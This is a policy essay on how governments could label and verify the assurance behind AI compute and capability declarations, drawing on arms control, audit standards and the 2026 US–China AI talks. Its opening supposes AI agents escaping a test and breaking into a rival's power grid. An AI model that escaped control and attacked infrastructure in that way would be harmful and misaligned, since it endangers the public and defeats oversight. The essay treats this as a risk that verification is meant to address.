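An incident may leave a government only hours to act. Suppose agents from company X escape from a test and break into a power company in the rival state. The rival's officials have to judge whether the other government ordered an attack. A government that had ordered one would probably also call it an accident, so officials should not be swayed by that claim. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the rival has noticed the break-in, because an attacker would want to stay hidden. It is also more convincing if it gives the addresses of the computers the agents used, the time they escaped and a way to stop them. The power company's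 engineers can compare these details with their own records within minutes.

Right after an incident, there is no time for an audit, so the government has to forward the company's first account to its rival unchecked and correct it later. Documentary review becomes useful after a few days, because first accounts often contain mistakes. A proper investigation, like METR's at OpenAI, takes longer still.

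### An illustrative calculation

Decisions about slowing down or keeping to a limit depend on line (c), the claim that company X made no other large run. A simple calculation can show how far each level of assurance might change a rival's mind. The percentages in it are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that company X made an undeclared run, and the declaring state then sends a clean report, meaning one that gives no sign of such a run. An honest company always gets a clean report, while a violator gets one 95% of the time under pass-through reporting, 80% under documentary review, 60% under limited assurance and 10% under independently verified attestation.

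Out of 1,000 such cases, company X would be honest in 800 and a violator in 200. Under pass-through reporting, all 800 honest cases and 190 cases of violation would produce clean reports, so 19% of the 990 clean reports the rival sees would be false. Under independently verified attestation, only 20 cases of violation would produce clean reports, so about 2% of the 820 clean reports would be false.

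These results assume that the government reports honestly. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance it would issue a clean report whatever the checkers found. At the top level, 100 of the 200 violators would get a clean report because their government covered for them, and another 10 because the checkers missed the run. Of the 910 clean reports the rival would see, 110 (12%) would be false.

| Level | Violators that get a clean report | Rival's estimate after a clean report, if the government is honest | Same estimate, with a 50% chance that the government would hide a violation |
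|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | 95% | 19% | 20% |
| Documentary review | 80% | 17% | 18% |
| Limited assurance | 60% | 13% | 17% |
| Independently verified attestation | 10% | 2% | 12% |

Better tests can't solve the problem in the last column. Even if the checkers found every hidden run, the government would still cover for 100 violators, and the rival's estimate would fall only to 11%. With the checks in the bottom row, the estimate would fall below 5% only if the rival put the chance of a cover-up at about 12% or less. A government that already does thorough checks would therefore gain more by letting outsiders watch them than by making them more thorough.

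The calculation is optimistic because it ignores the discrepancies that thorough checkers also find at honest companies. If 5% of honest companies failed the check at the top level, 40 of them would get bad reports along with 180 violators. A rival that retaliated after every bad report would be wrong nearly one time in five. It would need to give company X a chance to explain before acting.

### How much assurance a decision needs

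A rival deciding whether to slow down has something to gain and something to lose. If both sides slow down, it gains time to make its systems safer. If it slows down while company X secretly carries on, it falls behind. Let G be the gain, L the loss, and p the chance of a secret run. The rival expects to benefit from slowing down only if:

p < G ÷ (G + L)

The next table applies this to the estimates from the example.

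| Loss compared with gain | The rival slows down only if p is below | Least level needed if the government is honest | Least level needed with a 50% chance of a cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | 25% | None, because p starts at 20% | None |
| 6 times as large | 14% | Limited assurance | Independently verified attestation |
| 9 times as large | 10% | Independently verified attestation | No level is enough |

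The first row might describe a rival that delays one training run by a few weeks and can easily make up the time. The last row might describe one that dismantles a data centre or lets its best engineers leave. A rival could reduce the assurance it needs by slowing down in small, reversible steps and asking for a stronger check before each larger one.

A rival that started with 5% suspicion would not need a report for any of these decisions. A rival that started at 60% would still have about 13% suspicion after a clean top-level report, even from an honest government. Two states could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same declaration was good enough.

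### Detecting a violation in time

Arms control officials have long accepted that no inspection system will catch every breach. The Nixon administration considered verification "adequate" if the United States could identify a violation large enough to threaten it, and do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the stricter-sounding term "effective verification", but Paul Nitze, an adviser on arms control, defined it in much the same way to the Senate in 1988. He said the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefits. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that a system should reveal patterns of smaller violations.

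This test differs from an auditor's in what counts as important. If company X used 3.2 × 10^26 operations under a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 and declared 3 × 10^26, an auditor would call the error material. An arms control official might decide that exceeding the ceiling by 3% does not change the balance of power, and worry far more about an undeclared second run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The size of a dangerous run may fall over time as engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

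Timing checks is harder for AI than for many weapons. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If company X made such a run in January and checkers examined its annual declaration in the first two months of the following year, they might not discover the run until about 13 months after it ended. The company could have been using the model for most of that time. To catch the run in progress, checkers would need to inspect at least monthly or leave monitoring equipment in place.

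Nuclear inspectors base their detection deadlines on how long it would take to turn the missing material into a weapon. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allowed about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work before it could be used. For AI, the deadline would depend on how long a company needs to turn a finished run into an advantage.

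The level of assurance a rival needs would also depend on how quickly it could respond. A rival that kept its chips and staff ready could restart its own training within weeks, so it might tolerate slower detection than one that had shut everything down.

The standard leaves a lot to political judgement. Officials who want an agreement can argue that a likely violation is too small to matter, and opponents can argue that any violation matters. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on a figure, such as "a run above 10^26 operations, detected within 60 days", before they design the checks.

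### When inspection reveals too much

More inspection can make an agreement harder to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons, which are rare even though they would save both sides money. An inspected state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. If any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side would endanger the other, the two states can't agree, even if both want a limit.

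Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Iraq had reason for concern because inspectors who could go anywhere to look for weapons could also learn how the regime protected itself.

An AI developer facing inspection would have similar fears. The rival could learn how to train better models by looking closely at a training run, so inspections meant to slow the race might speed it up. The problem is worst for line (c), because a full account of the year's computing would include company X's work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

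Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which concluded that states find it hardest to agree on limits when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. AI chips meet both conditions. The same chips in the same building could serve customers in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon.

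A sealed facility could ease the trade-off by analysing fingerprinted records of company X's computing and revealing to the rival only whether they matched the declaration. Two states might then accept an agreement they would otherwise reject, as long as company X believed that the rival had not rigged the equipment to reveal the company's secrets.

States can also choose a narrower promise, such as one limited to very large runs in declared data centres. This would give the rival less protection, but the rival's inspectors would need to see less.

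### Comparing a declaration with intelligence

A rival can judge a declaration by its own observations as well as by the checks behind it. Under the first American and Soviet arms agreements, in 1972, each side relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites and other equipment it operated from outside the other's territory. The two governments promised not to interfere with these systems or hide weapons from them. In 1979, as part of SALT II, they also exchanged figures on their own missiles and bombers. No inspector had confirmed the figures, but each side could compare many of them with what it had seen from space.

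An unchecked AI declaration could be useful because it gives a rival a specific claim to compare with its own evidence. Suppose company X declares that its run used 100,000 chips at one site for 87 days. The rival's analysts estimate from satellite images that the site draws about 140 megawatts, which is about right for that many chips. But if they see the cooling equipment working at full load for six months, about twice the declared time, they can ask about the discrepancy.

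The images would not be conclusive, because they can't show what the chips were computing. But the declaration lets analysts focus on whether one site operated as described and spend more time searching for sites the government did not list.

In the earlier example, suppose the rival's intelligence agencies would independently expose half of all violators. Under pass-through reporting, 95 of the 200 violators would then get a clean report and also escape the agencies' notice. The rival's estimate would fall from 20% to 11%, lower than limited assurance would achieve without intelligence. This result would barely change if there were a 50% chance that the declaring government would cover for company X, because that government can't suppress the rival's satellite images. If the rival combined intelligence with independently verified attestation, its estimate would be about 6% despite the possible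 cover-up.

The real benefit would probably be smaller. A state that hides a run from auditors is likely to hide it from satellites too, so both checks may fail together. A dishonest government may also adjust the declared figure to match what it thinks the rival can see. This would be harder if the declaration had to include details that might or might not be visible from outside, such as the dates the company switched equipment on and off.

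A rival that uses intelligence to challenge a declaration also reveals what it can detect. If it complains that a building was too hot in August, for example, it shows how well its satellites measure heat. Intelligence agencies may therefore prefer to keep a contradiction to themselves, and the declaring state would not know that anyone had noticed. A neutral body with the right to ask questions could help, because the rival could suggest a site to visit without explaining why.

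For line (b), the dangerous-capability test, the rival may be able to test the model directly, which is easier for the United States than for China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, describes China's models as almost all open source, so American officials can download them and repeat a test. But in July 2026 the US government limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, and the company's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version. Chinese officials would therefore depend much more on declarations. American officials could still be wrong about China if a company there kept its most capable model private.

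### The US–China talks since May 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, mainly about the first two purposes in the table (learning about shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings). After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue.

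The leaders added some detail when Xi visited Washington in September. They agreed to create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the channel, but the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

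On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plans for the Shenzhen dialogue, where the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts. Six days later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

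Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase too vague to check (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

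The outcomes in these reports do not include a limit on training, a duty to declare compute or a right to inspect. Pass-through reporting is enough for the two governments to run an incident channel and exchange testing methods, so they have little immediate need for stronger assurance. The military promise is harder to verify because satellites can't show whether an officer approved a decision. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which neither country is likely to allow, so each government has to rely on the other's wish to keep control of its weapons.

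Even simple exchanges need staff who understand them. MacCarthy and Schonander write that at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, however, describes the American side as staffed by generalists.

Asia Society thinks that in both the US and China, the officials with authority are still not the ones who know how to test models. The US government's main testing centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't stop a release. China has no agency with clear power to assess the risks of its most advanced models. Either government could forward a company's claims, but neither is well prepared to give a high level of assurance on them.

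A US executive order of June 2026 may help American officials learn more about companies' models. It encourages developers to let the government test certain models, mainly for hacking ability, for up to 30 days before release. But the government will keep the benchmark classified, so a rival could not see the criteria. A test result would therefore be poor support for line (b), however carefully officials ran the test.

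### Modest exchange or a monitored agreement

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest, with technical experts meeting regularly to share ways to test for and reduce narrow risks, such as AI help with hacking or biological weapons. They oppose treating these meetings as a negotiation in which each side makes concessions. The governments might discuss red lines later, once they trust each other more. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is a 2024 statement in which President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each government favoured that policy for its own reasons, so neither's restraint depended on the other's.

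Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes a similar case for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because it considered this essential to its security, whatever the other did. The two would share some methods, provided these improved safety much more than capability. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which a country should want even its adversaries to use.

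Sheehan also explains how officials can learn from statements they can't verify. If Chinese officials say they test for a danger, American officials shouldn't simply believe them, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. An official who has never worked on such a test would struggle to explain why it failed the first time or which results were misleading. Sheehan thinks these conversations can build confidence in the other side's understanding, though not in its intentions, and that without such contact leaders will assume the worst.

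That is a good argument for exchange, but it doesn't help much with a limit on training. Engineers at company X could understand a danger and still carry out a secret training run. Sheehan doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now and treats them as a bonus. He accepts that his approach might not be enough as the technology develops.

Others want more ambitious talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would place some constraints on both countries' AI development. The analyst Paul Triolo has called for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander reject both proposals as unrealistic for now.

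Brundage and colleagues present AAL-4, the top of their scale, as the level of checking for binding agreements between states such as the United States and China. This matches the last row of the table of purposes. However, AAL-4 may not be feasible before late 2027, so if the two governments agreed on a limit in December 2026, they would have to begin with weaker checks or delay the limit.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI. Both could then take the time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other was racing ahead. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips through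 audited sites. Developing the verification technology would take one to two years.

The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had 20 million chips like company X's, 300,000 would be outside the system. Working together at 40% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days. But they would probably belong to many owners in many places, and anyone attempting such a run would have to gather or connect them without being noticed. The plan's security therefore depends on how widely the untracked chips are scattered as well as how many there are.

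Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The article argues that even the Chinese government could not do this secretly. The largest successful training run across multiple locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

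These proposals serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Officials could exchange testing methods now while engineers from both countries develop equipment for a later agreement. The main disagreement is whether self-interest will keep both countries careful enough without a limit. If a government would take less care whenever it feared falling behind, parallel efforts will not be enough, and its rival will need strong evidence about undeclared runs. If most dangers harm the country that creates them at least as much as its rival, modest exchange could achieve a good deal without inspections.

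Asia Society expects something between the two, built up over at least one to two years. It foresees technical contacts, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks that both governments already recognise. Biological Weapons Convention declarations show how little such measures may reveal if nobody checks them.

### What other governments have called for

Governments outside the US–China talks have asked for more checking of AI developers. In September 2026, a group of leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. By 22 September, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it. They called for mandatory tests before companies deploy their models, for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and for governments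 to share reports of serious safety incidents.

The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems reach agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, says this body would "verify compliance", which goes further. An institution could enable verification by training inspectors or approving equipment, and leave states to reach their own conclusions. To verify compliance, it would have to reach a conclusion itself, as the IAEA does. The statement does not make clear which the leaders meant, or how much assurance they would want.

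Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. In November, Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, whose text the Dutch government published (2026). Nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed it, but the United States and China did not.

The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They want independent third parties to evaluate models under the oversight of national authorities. Developers promised to support such evaluations, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The declaration also supports sharing information about serious incidents, and governments promised safe channels for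 whistleblowers.

A standard format could make line (b) easier to compare across companies and countries, and whistleblowers might expose an undeclared run. But neither statement calls for companies to declare their training compute or sets a level of assurance for the evaluators to reach. A government could follow both and still have nothing to tell a rival about line (a) or line (c).

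## Labelling the assurance behind each figure

One declaration can contain figures checked in very different ways. Inspectors may have repeated part of the training run for line (a) of the example declaration and rescored a sample of test results for line (b), while officials may only have read company X's paperwork for line (c). If the foreign ministry sends all three lines under the heading "verified information", the heading is accurate for the compute figure in line (a) but false for the claim in line (c) that there were no other large runs.

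This can happen without anyone lying, because an official who sums up several annexes in a covering letter needs one word for all of them and is unlikely to choose the least flattering. Grades for a whole company or product, such as the AI Assurance Levels and the Common Criteria levels, have the same drawback. The government could instead attach an assurance label to each figure, a short standard note of who checked it, how, and what they did not check. It could then send strong and weak figures together without misleading anyone about the weak ones.

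Intelligence agencies, climate officials, statisticians and auditors already label information, and an AI label could borrow something from each.

### Intelligence reports

Officers in NATO armed forces grade a report with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). The number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source but is only possibly true. Officers use F when they can't judge the source and 6 when they can't judge the information.

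AI declarations also need separate grades for the company and the figure it files. A company with an excellent record might file a figure that doesn't fit its electricity use, and one that has lied before might file a figure that the chip maker's sales records support. A new company with no record would get a source grade of F, which is fairer than treating it as unreliable.

The code's weakness is that each grade is an opinion. Officers tend to give matching grades such as A1 or B2, which suggests that their view of the source influences their view of the information. A rival government would also have little use for another government's opinion that company X is "usually reliable". It would learn more from facts, such as who employs the checker and which records the checker saw.

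American intelligence agencies separate the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgement. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might put the chance of a secret run at company X at 50% with low confidence, because there is hardly any evidence either way.

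The rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior officials had shown that such sentences confused them. The university also found that all the methods for setting confidence levels gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but only some took account of the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Two agencies could therefore both write "high confidence" and mean different things. A label on an AI figure should state the size of a possible error separately from the strength of the evidence, and should describe the evidence instead of grading it.

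### Greenhouse gas inventories

Governments report their greenhouse gas emissions in standard tables, where an empty cell could mean several things. The Paris Agreement's rules therefore provide codes, called notation keys, for cells without a number. The US EPA lists the following four, each of which could also be useful in an AI declaration.

| Code | Meaning in an inventory | Possible use in an AI declaration |
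|---|---|---|
| NE | Not estimated, although the activity may occur | Nobody counted the chips company X rents abroad |
| NA | Not applicable: the activity occurs but does not emit this gas | Company X owns these chips, but they can't train AI models |
| IE | Included elsewhere in the inventory | Company Y's share of a joint run appears in company Z's total |
| C | Confidential | Company X used these chips for the armed forces |

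The codes let a reader tell a missing figure from a zero. "IE" (included elsewhere) would also help officials avoid counting a joint training run twice when they add up the companies' figures.

Inventories also give uncertainty ranges, normally set so that the compilers are 95% confident the true value lies inside. A range is more useful to a rival than a word such as "approximate", because the rival can see whether the top of the range exceeds an agreed limit. But compilers can only allow for errors they have thought of, and the EPA's range for methane in 2015 did not include the later estimate. A range on a compute figure should therefore come with a note of the errors it covers, because a 5% margin for uncertain chip utilisation would not allow for an undeclared data centre.

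### Accredited statistics in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) assesses official statistics against a code of practice and accredits those that comply fully. The departments that produce the statistics can't award the status to themselves.

Until 2023, accredited figures were labelled "National Statistics". OSR found that users did not understand the term well and replaced it with "accredited official statistics", according to OSR's *Accredited official statistics*. OSR added a new badge in June 2024. The old name could easily have meant any statistics about the nation. "Verified" in an AI declaration is no clearer unless the reader knows what the checkers did.

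Some British publications already label figures individually. *Accredited Official Statistics status of Blue Badge statistics* has a table listing which statistics on parking permits for disabled people in England are accredited official statistics and which are other official statistics.

The regulator can also take the label away. OSR's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation* is most concerned about cases where a badge leads users to trust poor figures. In February 2026 OSR suspended the accreditation of Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics because data problems had affected every edition since 2015/16. Some readers may have relied on faulty numbers for about ten years, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on a label. OSR suspended 23 sets of statistics in 2025/26, and its *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that suspensions and cancellations have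 increased over the past two years.

Accreditation is a limited model. It covers how statisticians produce a set of figures, so two accredited figures may have very different margins of error.

### Audit reports with two levels

Auditors sometimes give different levels of assurance in a single report. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), staff guidance on the new standard ISSA 5000, includes a model assurance report for an imaginary company. The practitioner gives reasonable assurance on the company's climate disclosures and limited assurance on the rest of its sustainability report. Each conclusion has its own heading and identifies the disclosures it covers. ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability information (IAASB, 2025), but ISAE 3000 would remain the natural standard for AI declarations.

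Under ISSA 5000, a limited assurance report must warn that its procedures were less extensive than those for reasonable assurance. The guidance adds that practitioners must not describe their procedures in an "overstated or embellished" way. In another of its model reports, a practitioner who can't reach a conclusion leaves out the summary of procedures, presumably because a long list of tests could make readers think the figure had passed them. An AI label should keep the list, since a rival wants to know what officials tried, but display the words "no conclusion" prominently.

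The guidance also covers old figures printed beside new ones for comparison. Its first model states that in the previous year the practitioner checked only the climate-related risks and opportunities. A government that declares company X's 2025 compute next to the 2024 figure would likewise have to label both figures.

### Whether readers notice the level

Labels help only if readers understand them, and the evidence on whether readers understand assurance levels is mixed. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) gave readers either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some of the reports included statements comparing the two levels. Without the comparison, readers could not tell the levels apart. When only the limited assurance reports included it, as the standards required, only readers who already knew about assurance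 noticed the difference. When both kinds of report included it, less informed readers noticed too.

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers adjust their confidence. They showed 117 business students, standing in for small investors, and 110 experienced auditors an imaginary company's water-use figures, with an assurance report at one of the two levels. Participants rated their confidence in the figures from 1 to 11.

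| Assurance level | Students' average confidence | Auditors' average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7.38 | 7.52 |
| Limited | 6.49 | 5.80 |

The students' confidence was only 0.89 points lower for the limited assurance figures, while the auditors' was 1.72 points lower. Auditors know how little work a limited engagement can involve, though their ratings are not necessarily correct. Ordinary readers would probably do worse than these students, who had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before giving their ratings. At both levels of assurance, the students also rated the figures as less likely to be complete than accurate. Readers may therefore be able to judge a claim like line (c) separately if a label prompts them to.

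Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, studied reports that mix reasonable and limited assurance, which made up about 8% of assured social responsibility reports in 2013. Sheldon recruited 734 people online to read an imaginary drinks company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions, with either reasonable assurance, limited assurance, or a mixture. The type of assurance made no significant difference to how credible they found the emissions figures.

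Sheldon could use only 259 of the responses because many participants failed questions about the material, though some failed for reasons unrelated to assurance. In a first pilot, only 23 of 66 people correctly answered a question about the assurance they had just read. After Sheldon added comprehension questions, 21 of 29 did so in a second pilot. When the company had low emissions, participants found its overall report more reliable under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance. They may have been reacting to the tone of the wording rather than the amount of checking.

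A foreign ministry's trained analysts should read labels more carefully than online volunteers do. But ministers, legislators and journalists will also see the declarations, and few of them will know what "limited assurance" means.

### Words for probability

Readers also disagree about ordinary words for uncertainty. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

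Printing percentages beside likelihood terms helps readers interpret them as intended. Bonnie Wintle and four colleagues tested the American likelihood bands on 924 people in an online experiment, published in 2019. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning among participants who saw only the words, compared with 66% among those who saw the percentages in brackets after each term. Putting the percentages in a table that readers could open with a click, or in a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over a term, made little difference.

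The problem also occurs across languages. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the probability terms in UN climate reports in 24 countries. Readers generally underestimated how sure the scientists were, taking the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. A declaration between the United States and China would need translation, and numbers usually keep their meaning in translation better than phrases such as "reasonable assurance".

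Replacing the assurance levels with percentages, such as "88% assured", would suggest more precision than anyone could justify. Sheldon cites a survey in which audit firms in 11 countries reported an average of 60% confidence in a moderate (now limited) assurance engagement and 88% in a high (now reasonable) one, but these are auditors' opinions, not measured success rates. Sample sizes and margins of error are safer to print, because a checker can show where they came from.

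### A label for AI declarations

The new label proposed here combines these features. No government has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on readers. Officials must fill in each of its eight fields with a fact, "none" or a notation key. The entries below are invented.

| Field | (a) 3 × 10^26 operations | (b) Model failed the dangerous-capability test | (c) No other run above 10^26 operations in 2025 |
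|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Company X's engineers | Company X's safety team | Company X's compliance office |
| Who checked, and for whom they work | An audit firm that the government chose and pays, with no other work for company X | The declaring government's AI institute | Officials at the ministry that sends the declaration |
| Procedures | Counted the chips, metered the electricity, repeated 59 of 10,000 stretches of training | Interviewed four testers, rescored 200 of 1,000 attempts | Added up the company's chip log and compared it with sales records |
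| Access refused | None | The model without its safeguards | Log entries marked C |
| Share covered | All 100,000 chips; 0.6% of the training, chosen at random | 20% of attempts, chosen at random; one version of the model | Log for 150,000 declared chips; rented chips NE |
| Error range | ±5% | Success rate probably below 0.3% under the same test conditions | NE |
| Form of conclusion | Positive: correct to within 5% (independently verified attestation) | Negative: nothing found suggests a wrong result (limited assurance) | No conclusion (documentary review) |
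| Date and expiry | Checked 10 March 2026; lapses if the counting rules change | Checked 10 March 2026; lapses on 10 September 2026, or earlier if company X changes the model or its tools | Checked 10 March 2026; lapses when the declaration for 2026 is due |

A rival can see from the second field that every checker works for the declaring state or receives money from it. A phrase such as "independently verified" would be true of line (a), because the firm is independent of company X, but it could hide the firm's connection to the government.

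The error range for line (b) comes from the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts. The range doesn't account for better instructions or tools, or for the effect of the safeguards mentioned in the "access refused" field.

The share of attempts the institute rescored is just as informative. If company X had recorded one successful attempt as a failure, the institute would have had only a one in five chance of rescoring that attempt. A reader could not tell this from the words "limited assurance" alone.

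The expiry dates differ because a test result goes out of date faster than a compute figure. Line (c) covers a fixed year, so a rival needs a new declaration for the following year.

Few ministers will read eight fields, so the label also needs a short form beside the figure. For line (a), it might be "3 × 10^26 operations, ±5%; verified in March 2026 by a firm the government pays". For line (c), it might be "Company X's statement; officials read its records but give no conclusion". Experiments by Wintle and colleagues suggest that the key numbers belong in this short form rather than in an annex. Following Low and Boo, every label should show all four levels with the relevant one marked, so that someone who reads only one label still learns that higher or lower levels exist.

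### Labelling a national total

National totals are harder to label because they may combine figures that were checked in different ways. Suppose a government declares that companies in its country own 1,000,000 AI chips. Independent checkers have verified 60% of them, another 30% come from company counts with limited assurance, and the last 10% come from company figures that the government forwarded unchecked.

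One option is to label the total with the lowest level that applies to any part. The whole million would be labelled "forwarded unchecked". This rule is simple and prevents overstatement, but it hides the work done on 900,000 chips. It also gives the government little reason to check more chips, because the label would not improve until somebody had checked every one.

The other option is to report that 600,000 chips are verified, 300,000 are under limited assurance and 100,000 are unchecked. This gives the rival more information and rewards each improvement. But a reader might wrongly conclude that the total is 90% reliable. The possible error in the total depends on how wrong each part could be, as an example with invented margins shows.

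| Part of the total | Declared chips | Possible undercount | Chips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 |
| Limited assurance | 300,000 | 5% | 15,000 |
| Forwarded unchecked | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 |

The 60% is borrowed from the error in the 2015 methane inventory. With an error that large, the unchecked tenth of the total could be missing almost three times as many chips as the other nine tenths.

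Shares can also mislead because they are shares of the chips that companies declared, not of all the chips that exist. If the country had another 200,000 chips that nobody declared, checkers would have verified only half of the true total. Counting chips also ignores differences in speed. If each unchecked chip were three times as fast as the others, the unchecked part would hold 25% of the computing power. A government could exploit this by sending its checkers to the oldest data centres, so if an agreement limits computing power, the shares should be measured in computing power too.

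"Verified" also needs explaining. Checkers might have counted all 600,000 chips, or counted 6,000 and estimated the rest. Both methods can be sound, but the label should give the number they counted.

Governments should therefore report the share at each level of assurance for quantities, and the lowest level for claims that a single exception would refute. A rival can use the shares to estimate how many chips a country has. But knowing that 900,000 chips were checked does little to rule out a hidden run, because the other 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A national version of line (c) would need the label "forwarded unchecked", even though someone had examined most of the chips.

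Auditors can express a gap in an overall opinion. In one of the model reports, the auditor considers a company's report fairly presented "except for the possible effect" of a matter on which evidence was unavailable. The auditor may do this only if the gap is material but not pervasive, meaning it doesn't undermine the report as a whole. If the gap is pervasive, the auditor has to decline to give an opinion. An auditor might accept an exception for 100,000 chips in a million, but probably not for 500,000.

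### Revealing secrets and weak oversight

A government might object that detailed labels reveal too much to a rival. "Log entries marked C" suggests that company X works for a customer it can't discuss, and a low share of checked chips reveals that the government has few inspectors. The rival could also learn which data centres no inspector visits.

Governments can limit the damage from disclosure by giving less detail. A label can use "C" without naming the customer, and give the share covered as "between 75% and 100%" instead of an exact figure. If both states trust a neutral body, it could receive the full label and pass on a shorter one. Governments can also combine the figures for several sites, so that a rival learns how many chips checkers have seen in a country but not where the chips are.

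These measures work less well for line (c). A government that may mark any job as confidential can hide a training run by marking it "C", so the two governments would have to limit how much computing power "C" may cover. The limit for the whole country would have to be below the 69 million chip-hours needed for a run of 10^26 operations, and a large military programme might exceed it. If it did, the governments would have to find another way to examine the confidential work or accept that line (c) covers only civilian computing.

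The objection about weak oversight is less convincing. A government that conceals how little it checked is asking its rival to rely on more assurance than the checks provide. The rival may find out anyway, because the number of inspectors a country employs is hard to keep secret.

### Label inflation

Governments will also be tempted to call a figure "verified" after weaker checks if the label brings access to foreign chips or calms a rival. Officials may loosen the definition a little each year without telling an outright lie.

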